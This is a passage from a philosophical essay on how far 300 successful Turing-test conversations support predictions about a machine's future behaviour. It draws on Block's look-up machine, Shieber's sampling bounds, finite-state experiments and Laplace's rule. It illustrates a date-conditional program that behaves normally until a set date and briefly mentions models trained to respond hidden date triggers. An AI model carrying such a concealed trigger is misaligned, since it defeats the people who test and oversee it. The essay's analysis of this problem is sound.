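Prediction A is more like the question about weight. It concerns how the machine talks, and we can support it with what we have observed of its talk, whatever the machine is. Prediction C is more like the question about breathing, because what a thing does with a set of accounts depends on parts of it that no judge has seen. But the children had a great advantage over us, because an adult who knew the answer told them that the shark was a fish.

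### Clocks

We often predict how a thing will behave from its kind even when people made it, as they made our machine. If I see a clock for the first time, I expect its minute hand to go round once an hour and its hour hand once every twelve hours, although I know nothing about its mechanism.

*The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories* (Gelman, 1988) reports a study of whether children extend a new fact about one thing to others. The children heard facts about nine natural kinds and nine kinds of artefact, each containing an invented or unfamiliar word. For example, the experimenter told them that a clock with a pendulum "measures punctis", then asked whether the same was true of a digital clock, a watch and some salt. Preschoolers generalised about equally within natural kinds and artefacts. Second graders, who were about eight, generalised more readily within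 natural kinds, and were especially cautious when the fact about an artefact concerned what it was made of or had inside it.

The older children's caution makes sense. As Gelman explains, artefacts of the same kind tend to share a function, and their shape, material and internal parts can all vary as long as they perform it. A pendulum clock and a digital clock have almost nothing in common inside. Fashion and technology can also change an artefact quickly. In the 1920s, it was safe to predict that a car would be black, but only for a few more years, whereas giraffes will keep their colouring for a very long time.

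Function still supports prediction, because clockmakers try to make clocks that tell the time, customers return the ones that don't, and other makers copy the designs that work. Clocks therefore have a common cause of the sort Boyd's account requires, though it lies in how people make and sell clocks rather than in the clocks themselves. John Pollock's *Inductive Kinds* uses the term "inductive kind" for both natural kinds and artefact kinds that work in a similar way.

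We can predict much more from a narrower kind of artefact. Two clocks of the same model share a plan and a list of parts, so if one loses two minutes a week in a cold hall, the other probably will too. Computer programs are an extreme case, since two copies can have exactly the same instructions. If our machine's program also ran on a second computer of the same design, with the same settings and stored data, we could learn about as much about the second machine from the 300 conversations as about the first.

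Makers attend mainly to a machine's function, which covers only some of what the machine might do. We can't infer from a clock's accuracy that it will survive a fall. If someone built a machine to hold short typed conversations, we have reason to expect it to hold another, just as we have reason to expect a clock to strike the next hour. Before expecting it to talk for ten hours or look after accounts, we would need to know whether its makers also meant it to do those things and whether they had tested it on them.

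### People taken for computers

When the stranger held the same 300 conversations as the machine, we trusted the stranger more because we knew that he was human. Mark Halpern makes a stronger claim in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006). He argues that we accept any human being as a thinking being on sight. We may learn from conversation how well someone thinks, but if he talks nonsense, we conclude that he is stupid, injured, drugged or drunk, and still count him as a thinking being. Halpern is answering defenders of Turing, who often say that we credit other people with thought because they answer us sensibly, and that it would be unfair to hold a machine to a different standard.

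We can test this against a contest that Halpern describes, the first Loebner competition, held in Boston in 1991. Ten judges typed messages to eight terminals, six run by computers and two by people. Each contestant had fourteen minutes to convince the judges that it was human. One of the people, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a computer, and several of the judges thought that no human could know so much. Five judges took one of the programs for a person. Its subject was "whimsical conversation", and it mostly repeated pieces of what the judges had typed.

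Some of what happened supports Halpern. When that program repeated a judge's sentence, typing errors included, the judge thought a person was making fun of him and asked it not to throw his mistakes back at him. Another judge, whose program kept bringing up forest fires in West Virginia, decided that it must be a person pretending to be a machine. Both judges had decided they were talking to a person and then explained the strange replies as human behaviour, much as we do with a drunk. Children do something similar in reverse when they know that a lifelike object is a machine. Gelman and Markman describe an experiment in which Susan Carey showed children a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals. Nearly all the groups she tested denied that it could breathe, eat or have babies, although it looked like a monkey.

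The judges could not see who was typing, so they had to work out what they were talking to from the answers alone, as we do when we exchange letters with someone we have never met. Being human did not help Clay with the three judges who took her for a machine. Halpern is right that we usually regard the people in front of us as thinking beings because they are human, but answers can still be evidence of thought. We can treat being human as a sign of thought only if someone has at some point had reason to believe that human beings think, and what people say and do must be a large part of that reason. Similarly, a chemist can skip testing the next piece of copper only because people have tested others.

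Halpern also wrote that no computer had come "anywhere near real thinking", by which he meant original replies that respond to the thought in a question instead of rearranging its words. Language models now routinely give such replies, and his advice that judges penalise a terminal for repeating the key words of a question would no longer expose them. He had good evidence about the programs of his time, including fifteen years of contests in which they were feeble. His mistake resembles the one about swans. Skill at conversation varies greatly between programs, depending on how each one works, so "computer program" was too broad a class to support a prediction about it.

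### Which kind is the machine?

"Thing that talks like a person" may also be too broad a class, so we need to consider narrower ones. The machine might belong with thinkers like us, with other conversational programs, with mimics, or with recordings, which play back what someone stored in them. We would expect different behavior from each.

| If the machine is a... | A: conversation 301 | B: ten hours on new subjects | C: doing what it said it would do |
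|---|---|---|---|
| thinker | likely | likely, if its memory and stamina are like ours | about as likely as for a person, if its motives are like ours |
| conversational program | likely | depends on how programs of the same design have done | depends on whether such programs act as they say |
| recording | safe while the stored replies last | fails when they run out | no reason to expect it |
| mimic | likely, if the judge tests the same features | doubtful | little reason to expect it |

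The entries for a thinker depend on two uncertain assumptions. Nearly everything we know about how thinking beings behave comes from humans and a few other animals. A machine might think and still forget the start of a conversation after an hour, or have no interest in keeping its word. If so, thinkers would be like jade, which is two different minerals, and we would have examined only one of them.

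Classing the machine with conversational programs seems more modest, but we must first decide which programs to count. The winner of the 1991 contest and a modern language model are both conversational programs, but only someone who judged B by the first would expect the machine to fail within minutes. Boyd would advise grouping the machine with programs that work the way it does, and then looking at how those programs have behaved in long conversations and on practical tasks.

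Halpern gives a good imaginary example of a recording. In it, a man who knows no mathematics secretly owns the only copy of the first table of sines. He sells instant answers to people who need the sine of an angle, and they take him for a mathematician. They can safely predict that he will get the next angle right if it is in the table, but they would be disappointed if they hired him to survey a field. Similarly, the look-up machine's stored replies might include a promise to report the bank error, but nothing in its table would make it open the accounts.

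Unlike a recording, a mimic need not have a fixed store of replies, so there is no set time when it must fail. A hoverfly will keep looking like a wasp, but it will never sting. If the machine is a mimic, A is reasonable because it concerns the features that someone shaped, but the machine's promise about the accounts tells us only what a person would have said.

These kinds can overlap. A program might both think and mimic, just as an actor playing a doctor does both. Roberts gives an example of how to reason about a thing that belongs to several classes. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, we may expect him to be a socialist, until we learn that he also belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. Similarly, most of those we have met who talk like people can keep talking for an hour, which is some reason to expect the machine to do so. But an engineer who opened the case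 and found only a table of five-minute conversations would stop expecting it, even though she could have read all 300 transcripts without finding any sign of the table.

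## What no finite set of conversations can prove

The engineer read all 300 transcripts carefully and still found no sign of the table. Whatever the judges asked, a machine could answer every question as a person would and then go wrong on the next one. Mathematicians have proved several results of this sort, and the simplest proof takes only a few lines.

### One unasked question

*A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2015) describes a machine that answers yes or no and always gives the same answer to the same question. An observer with a book of right answers wants to know whether the machine can tell prime numbers from other numbers. She can ask as many questions as she likes and choose each one based on earlier replies, but she must eventually stop and either accept the machine as always right or reject it.

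If she rejects every machine, she is wrong about any machine that is always right. Otherwise, there is some machine, G, that she would accept. If G ever gives a wrong answer, she is already mistaken. If G is always right, we can choose a number she did not ask it about and imagine a machine, F, that answers exactly as G does except that it gets this one number wrong. She asks F the same first question and hears the same answer, so her method leads her to the same second question, and so on to the end, and she accepts F even though it is not always right.

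Every observer is therefore wrong about some possible machine, so no method of questioning is guaranteed to give the right verdict on every machine. An observer may still be right about the machine in front of her, and she may rarely be wrong.

The argument works equally well if we replace "the right answer" with "something a person might say". It needs only one question that nobody has asked, and judges will always leave some unasked. A judge who can type 1,500 characters in five minutes on a keyboard with 30 symbols could type more than 10^2,200 different messages.

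Maguire and colleagues think that intelligence is testable, even though no finite test can establish it with certainty. They compare the Turing test to an exam. A student might, by luck, have memorised the answers to exactly the questions asked. But if nobody can see the exam in advance, and the questions range over the whole subject and build on one another, a good mark should make us very confident that the student could have answered other questions too.

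This seems right about students who know little and have crammed, but it is less reassuring about F, which answers every question except one as well as G does and would do well in almost any exam. A hard exam can expose general ignorance, but it is no better than an easy one at finding a single exception in an unexpected place. We might still be able to show that such exceptions are probably rare if the judges chose their questions suitably.

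### Machines that change as they go

A conversational machine may give a different reply when someone asks the same thing twice, because its reply can depend on what has happened so far. Computer scientists often describe such a device as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its present state and the latest input determine its output and next state. E. F. Moore studied such machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), imagining an experimenter who can feed in inputs and watch the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

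Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine that behaves differently would have given the same results. Melse explains in *Sufficient Conditions for k completeness using Observation Trees and Apartness* that the hidden machine can have states that behave like those of another machine up to a certain point and then behave differently.

For a small example, treat a whole conversation as a single input, with only two possible outputs, pass and fail. A machine with one state that produces a pass will always pass. Compare it with this machine, which has three states and starts in state 1:

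| State | Result of the conversation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 2 |
| 2 | pass | 3 |
| 3 | fail | 3 |

After two conversations, both machines have the same record. A third conversation would tell them apart, but it would not rule out a four-state machine that passes three times and then fails. A machine of this design with 301 states would pass all 300 conversations in our record and fail the next one.

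If we know the maximum number of states the machine could have, a long enough run of passes can prove that it will always pass. Suppose it has at most two states and passes twice. If it stayed in the same state after the first conversation, it will always pass. If it moved to its other state, the second pass shows that this state produces passes too, and it has no more states to move to. By the same reasoning, *n* passes in a row are enough for a machine with at most *n* states, but *n* − 1 are not. Our record would prove prediction A if we knew that the machine had no more than 300 states.

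When there are several possible inputs, we have to try different sequences of them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has *r* states and no two of them behave alike, we can tell any two apart with *r* − 1 inputs, and no smaller number is enough for every machine. We can show that *r* − 1 inputs are enough by sorting the states into groups whose members we cannot yet tell apart. Before any input, there is one group. Each time we allow one more input, at least one group must split, because if a step produces no split, no later step will. After *r* − 1 steps, every state is in its own group.

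The earlier example fits this bound. If we treat the one-state machine and its *n*-state rival as a single machine, *r* is *n* + 1, so we need at most *n* inputs. To compare two machines with *n* states each, we need sequences of up to 2*n* − 1 inputs, restarting the machines before each sequence. Moore also showed that if we know a limit on the number of states, some finite experiment will identify an unknown machine without restarting it, as long as the machine can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, an early input might trap the machine in some of its states, and we would never see the rest.

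Our machine is a real computer with a finite memory, so it has a finite number of states, but that number is far too high to help us predict what it will do. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer, which could store about 165,000 binary digits, had about 10^50,000 states. A program needs only nine of those digits to count to 300.

Most machines are much easier to identify than these worst cases. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, but that a great part of them can be identified. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* reports that in practical applications, one or two inputs are often enough to tell any two states apart. This is encouraging if our machine is like the ones engineers usually study, but we can't learn whether it is from the transcripts. The judges also had no one to answer the "equivalence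 queries" that the paper's learning methods rely on, in which someone who knows the machine confirms that the learner's description is right everywhere or supplies a case where it fails.

### Turing's small program

Even when we know that a program is small, it can be hard to work out from its replies. Turing wrote a program at Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He disclosed that it used only 1,000 units of storage, but doubted that anyone could learn to predict its replies by observation in a thousand years.

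Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, suggest that the program simulated a cipher machine, perhaps a version of the one the German army used for its most important messages, which British codebreakers called Tunny. Tunny turned each letter into five binary digits and added five more generated by its wheels. The wheels moved after every letter, so the same letter was usually encrypted differently the next time. A ten-wheel version would have had between 23 and 59 positions on each wheel. With the wheel lengths Copeland and Proudfoot list, the wheels would have returned to their starting positions only after about 7 quadrillion letters. The settings of all ten wheels would have taken up 403 binary digits. Turing's 1,000 units of storage held 40,000 binary digits, which left plenty of room for the instructions.

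They acknowledge that this is speculation, since nobody has found the program. But if someone designed it to resist analysis, that would explain how something so short could do so.

Turing used the program to answer people who said that human beings could not be machines because no complete set of laws governs what we do. He replied that no amount of searching could show that there are no such laws. The program followed exact rules, which he had written himself, but an observer would have failed to find them. He had made the same point in a discussion at Manchester in 1949, when Michael Polanyi claimed that a machine can be fully specified and a mind cannot.

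Some later writers drew a stronger conclusion, which they called Turing's Wager. They argued that if a small program would take a thousand years to work out, the brain must take far longer, because it is far more complicated. Copeland and Proudfoot find no such argument in Turing's work and point out that the argument is invalid. A cipher is hard to work out because it is designed to be, and a more complicated machine that nobody designed to be obscure might be easier.

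The same goes for our machine. Its program must be far longer than Turing's, but someone presumably built it to give replies people can follow, so the extra length doesn't necessarily make the machine harder to predict.

### A program with a date in it

Here is an outline of a program that might have produced the record:

```
To reply to a message:
    type what a person might type
```

The second line stands for an enormous number of instructions. Here is a date-conditional program that uses the same instructions:

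```
To reply to a message:
    if the date is after 31 December, type random letters and stop
    type what a person might type
```

All 300 conversations took place before the end of December, so the extra line never had any effect and the two programs would have produced identical transcripts. In January, the first program will keep talking like a person, while the second will type nonsense. The second program's conversations are all "persome", like those in the earlier discussion of grue.

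The extra line makes the program slightly longer, which under Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction is a reason to expect the machine to pass in January. We start with all the programs that can be written in binary digits for some fixed computer. Before looking at the evidence, we give a program of length *L* a weight of 2^−*L*, so each extra digit halves the weight. We then discard the programs that do not fit the evidence and predict with the rest, in proportion to their weights.

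Suppose the extra line takes 100 binary digits. The plain program then starts with odds of 2^100 to one, or about 10^30 to one, over the date-conditional one. The record doesn't change these odds, since both programs fit it perfectly. A program might change on many other dates, but even if we add up the programs for every day of the next ten years, the odds in favour of the plain one are still more than 10^26 to one.

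These impressive odds come entirely from the weights, and nothing in the 300 transcripts justifies weighting programs that way. Defending the weights on the grounds that simple hypotheses have done well in the past uses induction to justify a rule of induction, which is the circle Hume described. Solomonoff proved that if some program is generating the evidence, the total error of his predictions stays within a limit that depends on the length of that program, however many predictions we make. This limit on total error does not rule out a wrong prediction for the first of January.

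The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which "talk like a person until 31 December, then type nonsense" is a single command, and the plain program needs an extra line to cancel the change. Defenders of the theory reply that switching languages changes any program's length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That is a good reply when the programs being compared have very different lengths, but ours differ by only one line, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

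Most of us would share the preference for the plain program anyway, and for prediction A it gives the answer we expected. It also counts heavily against the look-up machine, whose table would be far longer than any reasonable program for conversation. For prediction B, it may favor the answer we did not expect, because a program that tracks only the last five minutes could well be shorter than one that can remember ten hours of talk, and both would fit the record.

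We can often do better than counting digits by asking why anyone would have written the extra line. Programmers write date conditions when they have a reason to. Free-trial software, for example, may work for thirty days and then stop opening. If we learned that our machine was on a free trial until the end of December, we would expect it to fail in January, even if the program without the condition were much shorter.

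An emerald can be grue without detecting the date, because the date comes in only through our definition. But the date-conditional program can change the machine's behavior in January only if something in or around the machine is different then, such as the reading of a clock. This helps an engineer, who could look for the clock and disconnect it, or set it forward to January and hold a conversation now. She might still miss something, since the program could count its conversations or pick up the date from a judge who mentions the new year's sales. She could defeat the counting by restoring the machine's memory to the same condition before every conversation, but she can't stop judges from typing things that nobody has typed before.

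### Reading the program

If the engineer can read the program, she can sometimes prove in an afternoon what no number of conversations could prove. Suppose she finds that none of its instructions uses a clock, a counter or anything else that varies from one conversation to the next. She has then shown that the same messages will get the same replies in every possible conversation, as long as the machine follows its program.

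She can also work out particular replies. Turing's example is a wheel that turns a third of the way round every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. If we know the wheel's present position and what will happen to the lever, we can work out whether the lamp will be on at any later time. In the universe as a whole, Turing says, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow like this in machines that move between a few clearly distinct states. But we need to know the present state as well as the table. If we see only that the lamp is off, the wheel could be in either of two positions.

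No general method of reading programs can answer every question about them. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly report whether it would ever type nonsense. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, talks sensibly for ever if the checker reports that it will type nonsense, and types nonsense otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist. Turing gave a similar example, in which one machine has to determine whether another will ever answer "Yes" to any question.

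This result rules out a method that works for all programs. The engineer may still be able to prove things about the particular program she is studying, as she did with the clock. The result also assumes a machine with unlimited storage. A checker could in principle go through every state of a real computer, but the Manchester machine has 10^50,000 states, which is too many to check in practice.

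A more ordinary obstacle to prediction is the amount of work it takes. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too little or too hastily. He thought philosophers were especially likely to forget that we can know a fact without seeing all its consequences. In a 1952 radio discussion, which Maguire and colleagues quote, he said that one could in principle have predicted the odd things computers do, "but in practice it's usually too much trouble". He added that anyone who predicted everything a computer was going to do might as well do without the computer. The engineer might have no quicker way to find out what our machine would say in the ninth hour of a conversation than to run a copy for nine hours with someone talking to it.

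How much it helps to read a program depends on the program. Someone with the text of Turing's program could have quickly worked out a reply that observers might not have predicted in a thousand years. But a language model's instructions are fairly short, and its replies depend mostly on billions of numbers that were adjusted in training. In experiments, researchers have trained models to respond to dates, and an engineer could search every instruction in such a model without finding a date.

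Even if we understood the program perfectly, we could predict only what the machine will do if it works. In sections 193 and 194 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses the feeling that a machine's future movements are somehow already in it. When we look at a drawing of a machine, we work out how its parts will move as if they could not move any other way, and forget "the possibility of their bending, breaking off, melting". Saul Kripke read this as a distinction between an abstract program and the physical computer that runs it. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, objects that Wittgenstein's examples are pins, sockets and cranks, and traces them to kinematics, a branch of engineering that treats the parts of machines as perfectly rigid. On his reading, Wittgenstein criticized only philosophers who turn this assumption into a general picture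 of how rules determine what comes next, not engineers who make it for their own purposes.

Gandon's history is persuasive, but Kripke's distinction is the useful one for prediction. Turing also drew it. He called the machines in philosophical discussions "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects", which by definition never break down, and he called the faults of real machines "errors of functioning". The engineer's proof about the clock applies only to the mathematical fiction, and the machine in the next room might have a loose connection or a failing fan. 300 conversations without a fault are therefore evidence about the actual machine that no amount of reading could supply.

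### Whether the proofs apply to people

The proof about the unasked question applies to people as well as machines, because it does not depend on what is inside them. However long we have known someone, a different person could have said all the same things to us and would answer the next question differently. Maguire and colleagues point out that all our communication with other people amounts to a finite string of symbols. If a finite string could never be good evidence of intelligence, none of us would have grounds for thinking that anyone else was intelligent.

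People can also be date-conditional. An employee who has decided to resign on the first of January may be as helpful as ever throughout December. A machine that matched a person perfectly would have to be date-conditional to some extent, since people wish each other a happy new year in January and not in June.

We have no program to read for people, and there may be none to find if human beings do not run on anything like one. Some philosophers have hoped that the mind escapes the limits on programs that check other programs. Turing replied that people had asserted this without proof, and that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one.

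So the proofs give us no more reason to doubt the machine than to doubt a stranger who held the same 300 conversations. We have other reasons to trust the stranger more. A programmer can add one line that makes a program behave differently after a certain date and leave the rest unchanged, but nobody knows how to do that to a person. We have also seen a great many people go from December into January, and hardly any of them stopped making sense for long.

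## What a random sample of conversations can show

Block's look-up machine could pass every five-minute conversation and still have no reply in the sixth minute. If we predicted its future behavior from that perfect record, we would be wrong, and more five-minute conversations would not reveal the mistake. Stuart Shieber has argued that we can still rule out such a machine by combining a random sample of conversations with some physics. If he is right, we can use the 300 conversations to estimate how often our machine fails, though only for conversations like those in the sample.

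### How the look-up machine works

Block begins with every exchange that two parties could type in an hour. Because people type at a limited speed, the number of such exchanges is finite, though enormous. He imagines a very large, clever and well-funded team listing every exchange in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep that party's personality consistent, the team might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give at a teletype. The team then records the whole list on tape.

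When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for exchanges that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree with just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Either way, the machine only searches and copies. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of it. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

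The team must decide in advance how long a conversation can last. If they set the limit at an hour, the machine has no recorded exchange to use after that, and nothing it types in the first hour reveals this limit. Someone who watched a thousand one-hour conversations might become more confident after each one that the machine could talk for two hours, even though it couldn't.

Block answers the objection that a fair test would have no fixed length by saying that people cannot talk for ever either. Few could keep going for ninety years, and none for five hundred. This is a fair defence of his view about intelligence, but it doesn't make the machine any easier to predict, because we know roughly how long people live but can't work out from the conversations where the machine's tape of stored replies ends.

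### Throwing darts

Shieber accepts that a look-up machine is logically possible, so passing a Turing test does not strictly prove intelligence. But he thinks enough passes can make it overwhelmingly likely that a machine could handle most other conversations, and could do so without a look-up table. The philosopher James Moor had already proposed treating a pass as inductive evidence, and Shieber calculates how strong that evidence is.

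He compares the test to throwing darts at random at a black board with a single red region. The board is the set of all possible conversations, the red region is the set the machine would pass, and each conversation that a judge picks at random is a dart. If three darts out of four land in the red, the region could still be quite small. If 75 out of 100 do, it very probably covers more than half the board.

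Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would pass more than half of all possible conversations. He tests it on a random sample of *k* conversations and requires it to pass more than three quarters of them. A machine without the capacity would fail at least half of all conversations, so we should expect it to fail at least *k*/2 in the sample. To pass the test, it must fail fewer than *k*/4, which is less than half the expected number. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result about random samples, the chance of falling short of an expected number *μ* by a fraction *δ* is less than e^(−*μδ*²/2). Here *μ* is *k*/2 and *δ* is 1/2, so a machine without the capacity has a chance of less than e^(−*k*/16) of passing the test.

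| Conversations sampled (*k*) | Upper limit on the chance that a machine without the capacity gets through |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 |

Shieber was right that if we tested as many machines as there are people, we should expect none to get through by luck, but the figure he printed is wrong. He put a machine's chance of getting through 300 conversations by luck at 1 in 10^10, about seventy times smaller than his formula gives. With the correct figure, we can say only that we should expect fewer than about sixty machines out of eight billion to get through. But the formula gives an upper limit, and a tighter calculation puts the chance below 1 in 10^17, which is low enough to expect none.

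Our machine passed all 300 conversations, which is better than Shieber requires. A machine that would pass only half of all conversations has about 1 chance in 10^90 of doing that. If the judges sampled at random, we don't need to worry that our machine passed by luck.

These figures limit the chance that a machine which lacks the capacity would get through, which is different from the chance that a machine which got through lacks the capacity. Suppose a warehouse contains one competent machine and a billion incompetent ones, each with a 1 in 139 million chance of getting through. If we test them all, we should expect about seven incompetent machines to get through along with the competent one, so a machine that got through would probably be incompetent. To say how likely it is that a machine which got through is competent, we therefore need some idea of how common competent machines are.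 With 1,000 conversations, the chance of getting through by luck is so small that even a very rough estimate is enough.

Being able to pass half of all conversations is also a weak basis for prediction A, since a machine could do that and still fail four times in ten. Shieber allows us to raise the threshold, but this takes more conversations. If we require a machine to be able to pass 80 per cent of all conversations, and set the pass mark at 90 per cent of the sample, the limit becomes e^(−*k*/40). For 300 conversations, that is about 1 in 1,800.

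### Why the table would not fit

Sampling alone cannot reveal that a machine is using a complete look-up table. If its builders have prepared a reply for everything a judge could type in five minutes, the machine will pass however the judges choose their questions. Shieber responds that nobody could store such a table.

A machine could pass with only 300 stored conversations, which take up very little space, if its makers knew what the judges were going to type. If the judges choose at random, the makers have to prepare for most of the conversations that could happen. Ordinary English contains about one bit of information per character, so the next character is, on average, about as hard to guess as a coin toss. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of likely conversations and the size of the table needed to store them.

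Shieber estimates the largest possible table from how much information the universe could hold. Physicists do not expect information to be storable at scales below about 10^−35 metres. One bit in every cube of that width would come to 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He puts the volume of the universe at no more than 10^79 cubic metres, which gives 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. A table that starts with one bit and doubles with every character reaches that size after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say at 200 words a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the table would fill it after about 4,000 characters.

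Our judges typed, which is slower than speaking. At 1,500 characters in five minutes, a judge would need a little over two minutes to type 670 characters. That still fits well within a five-minute conversation if the judge does at least half of the typing.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation with newer figures and got 36.6 seconds. A store the size of the universe would be useless in conversation, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Once he allowed for this, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds, or about 94 characters.

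Turing seems to have thought of this answer himself. Proudfoot reports in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that Copeland saw it suggested in Turing's remarks in a 1952 radio discussion. The answer is that nobody could build a look-up machine that imitates human intellectual behaviour, because it would need too much storage, and that even if somebody did, it would take years to answer each question. In a 1950 forecast quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing imagined computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9. Shieber calculates that a look-up table of 10^9 bits could cover conversations of only about 30 characters, which is shorter than Turing's sample request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge.

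Block's answer to such calculations was that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a merely logical possibility is enough to refute a definition. That is correct, but someone deciding whether to rely on an actual machine can ignore machines that could not exist. His suggestion of a hybrid is more troubling for prediction. It would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Engineers could certainly build it, so the storage argument doesn't exclude it. We have to hope that a random sample would include conversations that neither the stored replies nor the tricks could handle.

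McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that tricks could shrink the table enough. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of 10,000 common words, and still counts about 10^367 possible messages at each turn. With 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree of possible conversations has more than 10^17,500 branching points. If a judge gives the name Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it, the tree needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, each followed by every way the conversation could continue. The table must also include pauses, since a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. An ordinary program would store the name and use it later, but an engineer who adds that feature, and then others like it, is no longer building a look-up machine.

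McDermott also points out that judges could expose a look-up machine by comparing their conversations. If it has one fixed reply at each point, two judges will get the same replies for as long as they type the same things. We could look for this in our 300 transcripts, though a machine that chose at random among several stored replies would be harder to detect.

McDermott's main disagreement with Block is over whether a machine that looks up its replies in a table has only the intelligence of a toaster. Suppose we had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. We could mechanically work out its reply to every series of messages that a judge could type in an hour, and store the results as a table. McDermott compares this to software that rewrites programs to make them run faster. He sees no step at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concludes that the table would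 be as intelligent as the original, but very short-lived. Even if he is right, only the original program could carry on after the hour.

### 300 passes and no failures

For prediction A, we want to know how often the machine fails. If we can treat the 300 conversations as a random sample, we can estimate this with a few lines of arithmetic.

A machine that failed in one conversation out of a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 without a failure, and one that failed more often would have a smaller chance. A record of 300 conversations without a failure therefore puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent. For any long record without failures, this bound is about three divided by the number of trials. But a machine that fails once in a thousand conversations has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row, so the record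 hardly helps us tell it from one that never fails.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that gives a probability for the next case. Suppose that, before the first conversation, we consider every pass rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The probability of *n* passes in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is the average of *p*^*n* over all pass rates *p*. To find the probability that conversation 301 will pass, given that the first 300 did, we divide 1/302 by 1/301 and get 301/302, or about 99.7 per cent.

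The probability that the next 1,000 conversations will all pass is 1/1,301 divided by 1/301, which is 301/1,301, or about 23 per cent. We should be almost certain that the next conversation will pass, but expect at least one failure in the next thousand.

The probability that the next 1,000 conversations will all pass depends heavily on what we believed at the start. Suppose someone first gave a 10 per cent chance that the machine never fails, and spread the other 90 per cent evenly over all the pass rates. After 300 passes, that person should be 97 per cent sure that it never fails, and 98 per cent sure that the next 1,000 will all pass. A follower of Laplace would also be nearly certain that conversation 301 will pass, but much less sure about the next 1,000. Laplace's figure seems closer to the truth here, since even real people would probably fail occasionally.

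Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. An engineer who understood how our machine works could also make better predictions than the rule does, and might be either more or less confident than it suggests.

### What the calculation assumes

These figures are correct only if each conversation is an independent draw from the same range as the one we want to predict, and if the machine stays the same throughout. Then the order of the conversations doesn't matter, so if exactly one of 301 will fail, the chance that it is the last one is only 1 in 301. We can't rely on that figure if we know of something that sets the last conversation apart.

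Shieber's formula requires judges to sample evenly from all possible series of remarks, and no judge does that. McDermott counts about 10^989 ways to fill 500 characters from an ordinary keyboard, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Judges type whatever occurs to them, such as a request for a sonnet or an addition problem, so our estimate of the failure rate applies to the kinds of conversations they tend to start. Shieber notes that judges who use what they learned in earlier tests to design later ones could, in theory, make errors much rarer than random sampling does. They might well catch more machines, but we could no longer use the simple formulas to estimate how often the machine would fail with an ordinary judge.

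The conversations must also be independent. If all 300 judges asked the same list of questions, they in effect held one conversation 300 times. If only 30 of our conversations were really different, the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 10 per cent instead of 1.

The makers of a program can replace it without telling anyone, and the record of past conversations would then describe the old program. Even if the machine stays the same, the judges' questions may change. Block concedes that a machine that looks up its replies in a store of recorded conversations cannot discuss anything that happened after the recording ended, unless its makers give it the personality of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

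Prediction A can meet all these conditions. If conversation 301 takes place soon, with a similar judge and the same program, 99.7 per cent is a reasonable figure, although it isn't accurate to a tenth of a per cent.

Applying Laplace's rule is less reasonable if conversation 301 takes place in January, because all 300 conversations took place before the end of December and so cannot be a random sample from both months. They were also all "persome", the made-up property that switches from talking like a person to typing nonsense at the end of December. If we apply the rule to "persome", the probability that the first conversation in January will be nonsense is 301/302. The rule gives the same probability that the machine will talk like a person, so we need some other reason to choose between the two predictions. The storage argument doesn't provide one, because it rules out only machines that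 are too large, such as a complete table, which would need more bits than the universe can hold. A program that switches to nonsense in January might need only 100 bits more than one that doesn't.

Prediction B is about a ten-hour conversation, and the record doesn't include any. We can't treat ten hours as 120 separate draws of five minutes each, because the machine has to stay consistent from one part of the conversation to the next. If the parts were separate draws, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 301/421, or about 71 per cent, that the machine would pass all 120. We would need a sample of ten-hour conversations, and 300 of those would take 125 days and nights if the judges held them one after another.

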